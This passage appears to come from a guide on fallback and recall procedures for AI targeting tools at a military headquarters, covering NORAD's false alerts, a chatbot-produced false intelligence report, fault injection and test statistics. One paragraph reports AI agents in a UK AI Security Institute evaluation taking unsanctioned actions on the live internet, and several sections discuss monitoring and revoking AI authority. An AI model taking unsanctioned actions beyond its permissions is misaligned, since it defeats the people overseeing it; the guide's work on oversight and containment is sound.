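| Intelligence summary | Goes out at 18:00 | 18:00, after which it needs a correction |

The headquarters should call the artillery battery first, because only ten minutes remain to reach it. An officer who called people in order of rank, or started with the team in the next room, might reach the battery too late. The last moment for calling off an action is hard to work out in a hurry, so it's better to write it down when planning the action.

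The recall message should say which item is in doubt, what to do and when to reply. For example, a message to a battery might read, "Do not act on 217, launcher at the crossroads. The image may be false. Confirm by 14:30 that you have stopped." The reply has to state what the recipient has done, since a read receipt shows only that somebody opened the message. If the battery doesn't reply by 14:30, the headquarters telephones the battery, and then the battery's superior. If a program received the item automatically, someone should check that the item is no longer in its queue.

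Recalling all 37 suspect nominations would also protect some real launchers for a while, because about 33 of the nominations are valid. The headquarters can reduce this harm by sending a "hold" message when it suspects a nomination is wrong, and a "withdrawn" message only after a check confirms it. A unit that can see the launcher could then ask the headquarters to lift the hold. The messages need authentication, because an enemy who could forge them could easily cancel strikes.

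A correction helps only if it reaches the record that people act from. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who said analysts missed public information about a school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound or failed to add it to the targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes a missed note that the target was a school. It adds that a process for checking the underlying intelligence was optional, and that it is unclear whether US Central Command used it. The two accounts differ on how much AI mattered, but in both, the information existed and the people planning the strike didn't have it in front of them.

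### NORAD's false warnings, 1979 and 1980

People can stop bad advice much faster if they have their own way to check it. The best-documented example comes from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of missile attack.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live computers showed a mass Soviet attack because someone had accidentally fed them data from a test scenario. According to the National Security Archive, a call warning of the attack woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser. He was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the warning was false.

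A faulty chip in communications equipment caused the next failure, in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other main command posts to check the lines, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

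At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the alert crews to start their aircraft's engines, so that they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Then the display showed land-based missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's command centre received a warning of submarine-launched missiles.

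Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the warnings were false. Satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to each command post as well as to NORAD, and the displays of this data showed no missiles. The warnings also didn't follow the sequence staff would expect from a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The command posts could only partly check the warnings against direct data, because the other radars sent theirs only to NORAD.

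Ending the alert caused a further problem. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for that conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but the aircraft still took off. The take-off did no harm, but it shows why a recall has to name the actions to cancel, since a general all-clear didn't stop one already under way.

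NORAD then tried to find the fault by running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June. On 6 June the error reappeared on the live circuits. Displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon again showed land-based missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to its standby computer only after this incident. It would have been safer to switch first and look for the fault on equipment not connected to the command posts.

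The changes that followed were sensible and mostly simple. NORAD added programs that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. It also installed a display of the messages it sent to other command posts, which it previously had no way to see, and changed the test message to a format without missile numbers. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, adds that NORAD's commander now released all outgoing warnings and that a separate $16 million test centre took software testing off the live system.

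The two reports differ on how serious the incidents were. GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people judged the data correctly at every step. Their description of the checks supports this conclusion about June, but it doesn't cover the night Brzezinski nearly called the president. The senators also asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were sorting out stray data.

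Staff at these command posts had a lot of practice. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and 147 more about possible threats to North America. With less practice, a headquarters that seldom questions its ranking tool would probably be slower. In 1985, GAO found that false events had continued after the changes at NORAD.

### The report about a Chinese ship

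The false report that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme was much harder to check. It circulated across the US military and nearly led US forces to board the ship in the spring of 2026, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* differs on one point, saying that the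 analyst supplied the classified material. If so, the chatbot's own access to intelligence would be less of an issue.

Unnamed officials caught the error shortly before the operation was due to begin, when they looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped produce it. The published accounts don't specify how much time was left or why the officials looked again. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the officials stopped the operation before anyone acted at sea.

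CNN's story rests on people it did not name, and more of them support some claims than others:

| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" | One |
| The report "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

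Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the underlying intelligence, responded to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Many newspapers have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN and so don't independently confirm it. The preparations to intercept the ship are fairly well supported, but the claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgement about what China might have done.

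If the account is right, the report's format gave commanders no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The Maritime Executive describes the report as formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. A label saying that a chatbot had made the identification would have given them a reason to check earlier. A link from the label to the line in the manifest would have been better still, because readers could have compared the two, though they would also have needed time to open it. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some officials think AI is putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that several sources think younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

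At NORAD, the people who received the warning could check the sensors within seconds. The commanders preparing to board the ship had a finished conclusion. By the time anyone checked it, other units could have filed copies or used it in their own assessments, and cancelling the boarding would not have corrected those copies or assessments.

### Finding the cause and testing the repair

Once the recall is under way, engineers can start work on the tool. Before anyone restarts it, they should save the inputs, the logs and the exact version of the model, since a restart can destroy the evidence. They also shouldn't assume a fault is gone just because the symptoms have stopped, as the repeated shutdowns at Swanwick showed.

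If a language model reports a launcher that doesn't exist, engineers may never learn why. There may be no broken part to find, and the same question may produce a correct answer the next time. When the cause can't be repaired, staff have to limit the damage from the next false report. They could, for example, return the tool to service only for statements that link to a source an analyst has opened.

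Once a repair is ready, engineers should first replay the saved inputs on a separate copy of the tool to see whether the fault is gone. They should then run older test cases, because a repair can break something that used to work. The copy must have no link to live users, as the false missile warnings of 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980 showed.

The next test is to run the repaired tool on live data alongside the analysts without showing them its answers. If they saw the tool's list first, their own answers would no longer be an independent check. The hidden output should also look nothing like a real nomination, so that nobody acts on it if it leaks. NORAD learned from experience that its test messages should not look like real warnings.

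Analysts at the example headquarters complete 16 nominations an hour by hand, so this comparison takes about three hours for 50 nominations. When the analysts and the tool disagree, somebody has to check another source, because the analysts make mistakes too. Suppose the headquarters accepts the repair if the tool gets no more than 3 of the 50 wrong. A working tool, which gets 2 percent of nominations wrong, would pass this test about 98 percent of the time, while a tool that still has the fault and gets 20 percent wrong would pass only 0.6 percent of the time.

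Smaller faults take much longer to find. The headquarters would need roughly 760 comparisons, or two days of continuous work by hand, to tell a 4 percent error rate from a 2 percent one with similar confidence. Comparisons made only in clear weather will not reveal a fault that appears only in dust storms, however many are made.

These tests delay the tool's return to people who need it. Three hours of testing means missing about 74 valid nominations, and two days means missing more than 1,100. A commander can judge when the delay is worth it by using the same reasoning that justified the fallback. Suppose the commander considers a wrong nomination 19 times as bad as a missed valid one. Returning the tool to full use at once is then better than continuing by hand if the chance that the repair has failed is below one in three. If a wrong nomination is 100 times as bad, the chance has to be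 below about 9 percent.

The commander has a point, at least about the longer test. If the repair had an even chance of success before the short test, passing that test lowers the chance that the repair failed to about 0.6 percent, low enough for either ratio. The headquarters can then look for smaller faults while the tool is back in limited use.

### Restoring functions in stages

Returning one function at a time limits the harm if the tests missed something. The following plan is one possibility for the example headquarters:

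| Stage | What the tool may do | Evidence needed first | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run unseen beside the staff | Cause found or contained, saved inputs replayed correctly | The engineer responsible for safety |
| 2 | Rank detections from one sensor, with every nomination checked against another source | No more than 3 errors in 50 comparisons | The head of the targeting team, with the engineer's agreement |
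| 3 | Rank detections from both sensors with normal review | A longer comparison that includes the conditions of the fault | The commander, on advice from the engineer and the lawyer |
| 4 | Send data directly to other software | Recall complete, old queues empty, each link tested | The commander |

The direct links come last because they bypass the analysts. Each stage should also have set conditions for moving the tool back a stage, such as three rejected nominations in an hour. Any analyst should be able to order that step, because moving the tool back should be easier than moving it forward.

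Since JSP 936 doesn't name a reviewer, the headquarters should name its reviewers in writing, with deputies for the night shift. The person who most wants the tool back shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it works, because a targeting chief with 144 unworked detections will easily believe that the repair succeeded. The engineer can delay the tool's return if the evidence is weak, and the commander, who answers for both missed and wrong targets, can decide how much risk to accept.

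### The Patriot shooting of 2 April 2003

Leaving a safe state can be dangerous even when no component has failed. On 2 April 2003, eleven days after an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

Some accounts describe this as a mistake in leaving a safe state. The launchers were on standby, so they could not fire, but their control system was still in automatic mode. When a missile appeared to be approaching, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently meaning only to prepare them. The system then fired without waiting for a further order.

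The official explanation instead emphasizes poor identification of friendly aircraft and poor sharing of information about the airspace. It comes from a January 2005 public summary by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board also found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This last finding fits the story about the launchers but doesn't confirm the order of events, so the story remains a reported account rather than an established one.

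The hazard is real whether or not it explains this shooting. The launchers can be on standby or ready, and the controls can be manual or automatic. Nothing can fire while the launchers are on standby. Once they are ready, a person still has to decide to fire in manual mode, but in automatic mode the system can fire without another human decision. A crew on standby can forget which control mode it is in because the mode makes no difference until someone sets the launchers to ready.

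A headquarters can create the same trap. The automatic link to the artillery has no effect while the gate is closed, but if the link is on, an officer who reopens the gate to look at a few nominations may send them straight to the guns. If the gate has been holding nominations since the fault, all of them could go out at once, including the ones the headquarters has just recalled. A restart may also have reset the tool's limits to their original values or left off a monitor that engineers disabled during the repair.

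The order to return therefore needs a separate hazard analysis from the order to fall back. The team should list every setting that has no effect in the safe state and work out what each one will do when the system leaves it. It should then set the sequence of steps. For the headquarters, that means emptying the old queue, turning the automatic links off, confirming the limits and monitors, and only then opening the gate. A second person should read each setting aloud from the display before the officer gives the order. The analysts should keep their manual list going until the last stage is complete, so that they can still fall back to it.

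## Verifying that the fallback works

A headquarters can have a good monitor, a gate, a spare model and trained analysts, and still discover during a battle that they don't work together. To find out sooner, it needs evidence that:

- the monitor notices the fault
- the switch stops the bad advice before anyone acts on it
- the fallback channel can carry the work for as long as necessary
- the staff know which mode they are in.

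It is easy to neglect what the staff know, but it can matter as much as the equipment. An online guide to finding hazards, the Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, gives the example of an aircraft that loses its brakes. If the crew don't know, the aircraft runs off the runway at high speed, which the guide classes as catastrophic. If they do know, they can choose a more suitable airport and alert the emergency services, which lowers the class to hazardous. (The guide labels both cases as losses without warning, but the second makes sense only if the crew know.)

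### Listing what can fail

In failure modes and effects analysis, a team works out how each part of a system could fail, what would happen next and whether anyone would notice. The Ministry of Defence guide describes a similar analysis for functions, including warnings and tasks that people perform, so a team can begin before it has chosen the hardware. The table uses the guide's six headings to analyse the function "hold the tool's nominations during a fallback".

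| Heading | What could happen at the gate |
|---|---|
| Normal performance | The gate also holds a valid nomination of a launcher that is about to fire |
| Degraded performance | It removes nominations from the screens but still sends them to the route-planning program |
| Incorrect functioning | It closes when nothing is wrong |
| Absence of function | It stays open after an alarm |
| Human error | An officer reopens it before emptying the old queue |
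| Wrong timing | It closes after the artillery has received a bad nomination |

For each row, the team estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, and changes the design where it can. For example, a gate that stays open is most dangerous if the screens show it as closed, so the screens should show the gate's measured position instead of the last command it received.

This method usually takes one failure at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations. A fault tree covers these by working backwards from a bad outcome, such as staff acting on advice the tool gave during a fault, to its possible causes. The team notes which causes could produce the outcome alone and which could do so only in combination.

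Suppose the monitor misses 5 percent of faults, the switch fails 1 percent of the time, the fallback channel is unavailable 3.6 percent of the time and the staff mistake the mode 2 percent of the time. If these are independent and any one is enough to defeat the fallback, the chance that it fails is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.964 × 0.98) = 11 percent

A switch ten times as reliable would reduce this only to 10.3 percent, whereas halving the monitor's misses would reduce it to 8.8 percent. A supplier's figure for the switch is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the whole fallback. The tree also shows shared causes of failure, such as a login service that appears on the branches for both the spare model and the raw reports.

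### Proving the switching logic

Engineers can prove some properties of a gate because its logic is small. Suppose the gate has three modes (normal, restricted and closed) and stores five yes-or-no facts, such as whether an alarm is active and whether the permit signal is arriving. It then has 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible states. A program called a model checker can check a rule such as "the gate is never open while an alarm is active" in every state that any sequence of events could reach.

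Model checking can reveal errors that testing would probably miss. For example, an alarm closes the gate at 14:00, and at 14:20 an officer decides it was false and orders the gate to reopen. A tenth of a second before the order, a second alarm arrives for a different fault. If the order clears every active alarm, the gate opens with the second fault still present. A tester would rarely reproduce that timing, but the model checker would find the sequence. Engineers could then require each order to specify which alarm it clears.

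The proof covers only the rules that engineers thought to check and the version of the logic they gave to the program. It can't show that the tool has no other route for its output, or that the monitor raises an alarm when it should.

Proving that the AI itself ranks targets correctly is much harder, because nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels are a launcher. ISO/IEC lists the lack of such a specification among the problems of verifying AI. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence warns that engineers often can't trace a requirement to the details of a trained model, which makes it difficult to confirm that the software meets the requirement.

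### Injecting faults

Fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault and recording what happens, can test the monitor, the switch and the staff together. The US Department of Defense's manual for operational tests of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires testers to connect the real system to simulated surroundings so that they can explore failures and degraded conditions safely. It also requires survivability tests to include attacks such as poisoned data and deceptive inputs.

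A headquarters could begin with these four faults:

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor | Move every position from one drone by 500 metres | A comparison with radar raises an alarm, and the gate restricts that drone |
| Stale data | Replay two-hour-old images with current timestamps | The monitor notices that the images don't match the drone's position |
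| Lost link | Unplug the console that sends permits | The gate closes within 30 seconds, and every screen shows the change |
| Plausible false text | Add an invented launcher to a summary of thirty reports | The gate holds the sentence, or an analyst finds that no report supports it |

The details affect how much each trial proves. Old images with their original timestamps test only a simple input check, which should catch them. False text should cite a real report that doesn't mention the launcher, because a program can catch a sentence with no citation. Testers should also inject the same fault into the tool and its fallback. At Swanwick, a valid flight plan in which two places shared a code shut down both the main system and the backup. Testers who had given both systems a similar plan would have found that neither could handle it.

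Fault injection can also measure the proportion of wrong nominations that review catches, which strongly affects the choice of safe state. Suppose testers plant 100 wrong nominations at the example headquarters and the analysts catch 50. The true proportion is then probably between 40 and 60 percent. For that range, falling back during the sensor fault is worthwhile when k, the harm of a wrong nomination relative to a missed valid one, exceeds a threshold that lies between 3.8 and 6.1. Before the test, the threshold might have been anywhere from 3.0 to 10.8.

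Analysts who see an error in every fourth nomination will soon start looking for errors, so the testers should plant errors at a realistic rate. At one in 50, planting 100 errors takes 5,000 nominations, or 125 hours of work. The exercise also needs its own copy of the system, or a second gate that blocks every planted item, because a leaked test nomination is a false target report.

A recent British incident provides a real containment time, although it was neither military nor a planned fault-injection test. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, then stopped the runs and isolated the machines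 within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

An hour would be too slow for the example headquarters, where a bad nomination can kill someone after 62 minutes. The institute also counted its hour from when it detected the transfers, so the figure excludes the time the agents had already been active.

### Withdrawing the AI without notice

Injecting faults tests whether the equipment reacts, but evaluators also have to take the AI away without warning to learn whether the staff can do the work without it.

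The exercise director should choose the time at random, including nights and weekends, and tell only the people needed to keep the exercise safe. During real operations, a second team should keep working with the AI in parallel, and anyone should be able to stop the exercise with an agreed word. A simulated operation is safer and lets the director know the right answer for every target, but staff may guess that it is an exercise.

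Observers should record when the first person notices, when the last old list disappears, and how many valid and wrong nominations leave the headquarters each hour. They can also ask people at several desks which mode the system is in. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The exercise should last at least two shifts if the plan relies on manual work for that long, because a rested team that can work by hand for an hour may still fail overnight.

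The director should report the slowest results as well as the average. Suppose the headquarters reaches the safe state after 10 minutes in 18 of 20 exercises and after 60 minutes in the other two, for an average of 15 minutes. If the monitor takes 15 minutes to detect a fault, only 47 minutes remain before someone could die, so the fallback was too slow in two of the 20 exercises. Eurasia Review also argues against relying on averages and recommends measuring how long it takes to revoke authority across a whole deployment, with confirmation from records the AI can't alter.

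An exercise can also reveal that the fallback channel no longer exists. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports an official's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. If a fallback plan sends staff back to one of those systems, someone needs to confirm that it still runs, receives data and has users who know how to operate it.

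The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 was a poor test of fallback, even though it took an AI model away from real users. Staff had six months to phase out Claude, and some delayed replacing it because they expected the dispute to end. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, some staff searched large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel instead of using Claude. They evidently had some manual fallback, but the report gives no figures for its speed or accuracy.

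### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the example headquarters, the main claim might be that after a sensor fault, the headquarters reaches the safe state before anyone acts on bad advice and can stay in it for two shifts. Separate claims about the monitor, the switch, the fallback channel and the staff support this main claim.

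Writing the argument down exposes gaps between a claim and its evidence. Suppose the team claims that eight analysts can produce 16 nominations an hour for two shifts, but tested them for only one hour on a weekday morning. An assessor can see at once that the claim needs longer tests, including one at night.

The Military Aviation Authority points applicants to AMLAS, a University of York method with ready-made patterns for safety arguments about machine learning. The Authority also wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any risk estimate, and operators to keep looking for evidence that the system is unsafe once it is in service. A team can make this search easier by stating in advance what would disprove each claim. For example, a single exercise in which the switch takes more than 47 minutes after detection would disprove the claim that it is always fast enough.

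Eurasia Review argues that an organisation should have to justify an AI's continued authority, so a loss of reliable records should lead to a proportionate cut in its permissions. This rule is sound for a planned campaign, but during a missile attack a crew could lose more by restricting a working system than by leaving it unrestricted. The commander should therefore decide beforehand which missing records justify which restrictions.

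### How many clean trials are enough

A fallback that has never failed in testing may still fail often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For large n, this bound is about 3/n.

| Trials, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one trial a week |
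|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 12 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 1.1 years |
| 299 | 1% | 5.7 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 57 years |

Showing a failure rate below 1 percent therefore takes 299 clean trials. Even a switch that fails only once in 1,000 uses has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in those trials. A team that wants to allow for one failure should plan 473 trials from the start. If engineers repair the switch after a failure, the count should start again, because they are now testing a different switch.

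These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and scripted trials rarely are. A team might run 30 scenarios ten times each and report 300 successes. If each scenario always gives the same result, the repeats add nothing, so the team has only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is 9.5 percent, not 1 percent. Staff also learn the scripts, so their tenth attempt is weak evidence of how they would handle a surprise.

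The trials also need to resemble real use. If all 300 take place in clear weather but dust storms cover 10 percent of operating hours, the results are consistent with a switch that fails 1 percent of the time in clear weather and every time in a storm, for an overall failure rate of 10.9 percent. More clear-weather trials would not reveal the storm failures. CNAS (2025) also cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

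Testers can draw scenarios at random from recorded operations, then add rare dangerous ones and report those results separately. Under JSP 936, teams should, where possible, collect verification data separately from training data and include edge cases inside, on and beyond the boundary of the operational design domain. The American manual goes further by having an independent set of test data withheld from the developers, so they can't tune the model to pass.

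### Faults that hide between tests

A standby computer can break while nobody is using it, and the staff will find out only when they test it or need it. If such faults occur at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours reveals them, the average chance that the computer is broken when needed is about:

λT/2

λT is approximately the chance that a fault occurs between two tests. On average, a fault begins halfway through the interval, which is why the formula divides by two. At λ = 0.0001 an hour, or one fault every 10,000 hours, monthly tests give 0.0001 × 720 / 2 = 3.6 percent. Weekly tests give 0.84 percent.

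A second standby computer reduces the risk considerably if the two fail independently. If both are tested at the same time, the chance that both are broken is about (λT)²/3, or 0.17 percent for monthly tests. This is a little more than 3.6 percent squared because both computers are most likely to be broken just before their shared test.

Suppose now that a fraction β of the faults affects both computers at once, as a shared power supply or a bad software update would. The formula becomes:

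((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β = 0.1, the result is 0.14 + 0.36 = 0.50 percent. The tenth of faults that the computers share accounts for most of the risk, so removing a shared cause would help much more than adding a third computer that shares it.

| Standby arrangement | Average chance of no working computer |
|---|---|
| One, tested monthly | 3.6% |
| One, tested weekly | 0.84% |
| Two, tested monthly on the same day, no shared faults | 0.17% |
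| Two, tested monthly on the same day, a tenth of faults shared | 0.50% |
| Two, tested monthly but 15 days apart, a tenth of faults shared | 0.27% |

Testing the two computers 15 days apart nearly halves the risk without adding any tests. A shared fault then stays hidden for at most 15 days, provided that when one computer fails, staff check the other.

An incomplete test leaves much more risk than these figures include. Turning on the spare computer, for example, may not reveal that its copy of the map is a year old or that it can't handle 40 detections an hour. Suppose the monthly test reveals only nine out of ten faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full test once a year. The average for one computer then rises from 3.6 to 7.6 percent, and running the incomplete test every week reduces it only to 5.1 percent.

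Testing also takes the fallback out of use. A daily one-hour test would make it unavailable 4.2 percent of the time, which is more than hidden faults would under monthly testing. Short daily checks with an occasional full test are usually better.

### Why machine-learning errors don't fit these formulas

The hidden-fault formulas suit parts that break at random, such as power supplies, radios and disks. A machine-learning error is usually what ISO/IEC calls a systematic failure. Such a failure follows deterministically from a certain cause, and eliminating it requires changing the design, the procedures or something similar.

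A model that mistakes a new enemy launcher for a truck has had this weakness since its training ended, so the failure rate λ has no useful meaning here. Weekly tests with pictures of old launchers will never reveal the error, but a single test with pictures of the new one may. The choice of pictures therefore matters more than the test interval T. Regular tests are still useful because the enemy's equipment and the weather change, but each test needs new pictures.

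The formula for two computers fails even more badly. Two copies of the same model share every such error, so β is 1 and the second copy gives no protection. Models from different companies also share many errors, and a team cannot get β for them from a table of hardware faults. The team would have to estimate β by giving both models the same difficult cases, and the result would apply only to cases of that kind.

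The 3/n rule doesn't need a constant rate of breakage, so it can apply to a model, but only for inputs like those in the trials. If the new launcher appears in one image out of 1,000 during the tests and one out of ten in the next battle, the old bound no longer holds. An enemy who knows about the weakness can choose how often to exploit it. A language model's answers also vary, which can make its errors look random, but asking the same question 299 times gives a bound only for that question.

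A team can therefore use the hardware formulas for the standby computers and links, estimate the model's ordinary error rate by sampling, and search for inputs that cause errors. It should not combine the results into one precise probability of failure.

### What an update invalidates

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, data, equipment and people. When one of these changes, the team has to decide which results still apply.

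| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Error rates, confidence thresholds, false text, the share of errors that review catches, behaviour outside the domain |
| New sensor or data feed | Input checks, domain limits, comparisons between sources |
| New processor or operating system | Timing, heartbeats and a sample of earlier cases |
| New gate software | The proof, lost-link trials and a check of every output path |
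| New fallback model | Its speed, its accuracy and the errors it shares with the main model |
| New staff or procedures | Withdrawal exercises |

A new model can lose an old ability while gaining a new one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to show that the AI still performs satisfactorily after a substantial change to the system that hosts it, such as a new operating system. ISO/IEC warns that if a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

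Separating the parts saves work when only the model changes. The monitor's thresholds need new tests, but the proof of the gate still holds and the standby computers are as reliable as before.

The American goal of putting new commercial models into use within 30 days of release leaves time for some of these tests. At five minutes each, a computer can run 299 automated fault injections in about 25 hours. The example headquarters can make 760 comparisons between the model and its analysts in two days. The short deadline most reduces the evidence about people, because if the headquarters holds one withdrawal exercise a week, it can fit in only four, and four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 percent.

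The testing workload also grows with the number of suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon expanded its list of approved suppliers for its most highly classified networks from one to eight in May 2026, without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. If each of the eight released a new model every three months, testers would receive one about every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry add that the June presidential memorandum did not make any office responsible for assurance or direct funding for it.

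Military certification has often taken much longer than 30 days. A contractor told Military Times that recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months, and the head of another company said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Both had a commercial interest in military software, and some of that time may go to paperwork that does little for safety. Still, a team that cuts a year of work to 30 days should be able to list the tests it dropped.

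A reasonable compromise is to give the new model limited work while the old one remains available, then widen its use as the slower tests finish. This lets the staff use a better model without relying on evidence gathered from the old one.

### Public test results

The public record contains rules for testing military AI and some general test results, but very little about fallback. The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to support the monitoring of AI in service, including ways to "revert to prior versions or safer modes". However, the edition that took effect in December 2024 excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it provides no procedures for the language models that Maven now uses. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) provides guidance on tests during development,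 not test results.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports independently to Congress on how military systems perform. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on several command systems but none on Maven. The omission doesn't show that Maven is untested, because the office also issues classified assessments, and its reporting year ended in September 2025, months before the Iran campaign.

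The report's general figures are a reason to ask how realistic any test was. DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the shortfalls included testing equipment that differed from the fielded version, unrealistic conditions and too little data. The evaluations cover many kinds of equipment, so these proportions may not apply to decision-support AI.

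Vincent's account of Maven's move away from Claude includes no test results. None of these sources gives a measured time to fall back, an error rate for the fallback channel or the result of an exercise in which staff lost the AI without warning. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects and gave no update on them. An assessor will probably have to ask the project team for evidence that the fallback works.

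### A checklist for assessors

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What can fail? | An analysis of every function, including human tasks, and a fault tree with shared causes marked | It covers only hardware |
| Is the switching logic right? | The rules checked and the version proved | The installed version is newer |
| Does all output pass through the gate? | A list of output paths and a blocked test message for each | Nobody has checked the links to other software |
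| Does the monitor notice? | Detection rates and delays for each injected fault, including false text, with the false alarm rate | The only tests were crashes |
| Is the fallback fast enough? | The longest time from fault to safe state, and the shortest time from fault to harm | The team reports only an average |
| Can the fallback channel carry the work? | Speed and errors measured over full shifts, including nights | The figures are estimates |
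| Do staff know the mode? | Answers from several desks during a withdrawal exercise | The evidence is a picture of the display |
| Are there enough trials? | The number of trials, failures and distinct scenarios, with the upper bound | Hundreds of trials repeat a few scripts |
| Could a standby fault stay hidden? | Test intervals, faults found and faults the test can't reveal | The standby has never carried a full load |
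| What do the tool and fallback share? | A list of shared parts and a trial in which each one fails | Two models count as independent because two companies made them |
| Can staff stop and recall everything? | Records, from systems the AI can't alter, of stopped processes and contacted recipients | The only confirmation comes from the AI |
| Is the evidence current? | The model, monitor and gate versions for each result | The results predate the latest update |
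| What remains unknown? | Known gaps, the person who accepted each one and the results that would reverse that decision | The list is empty |
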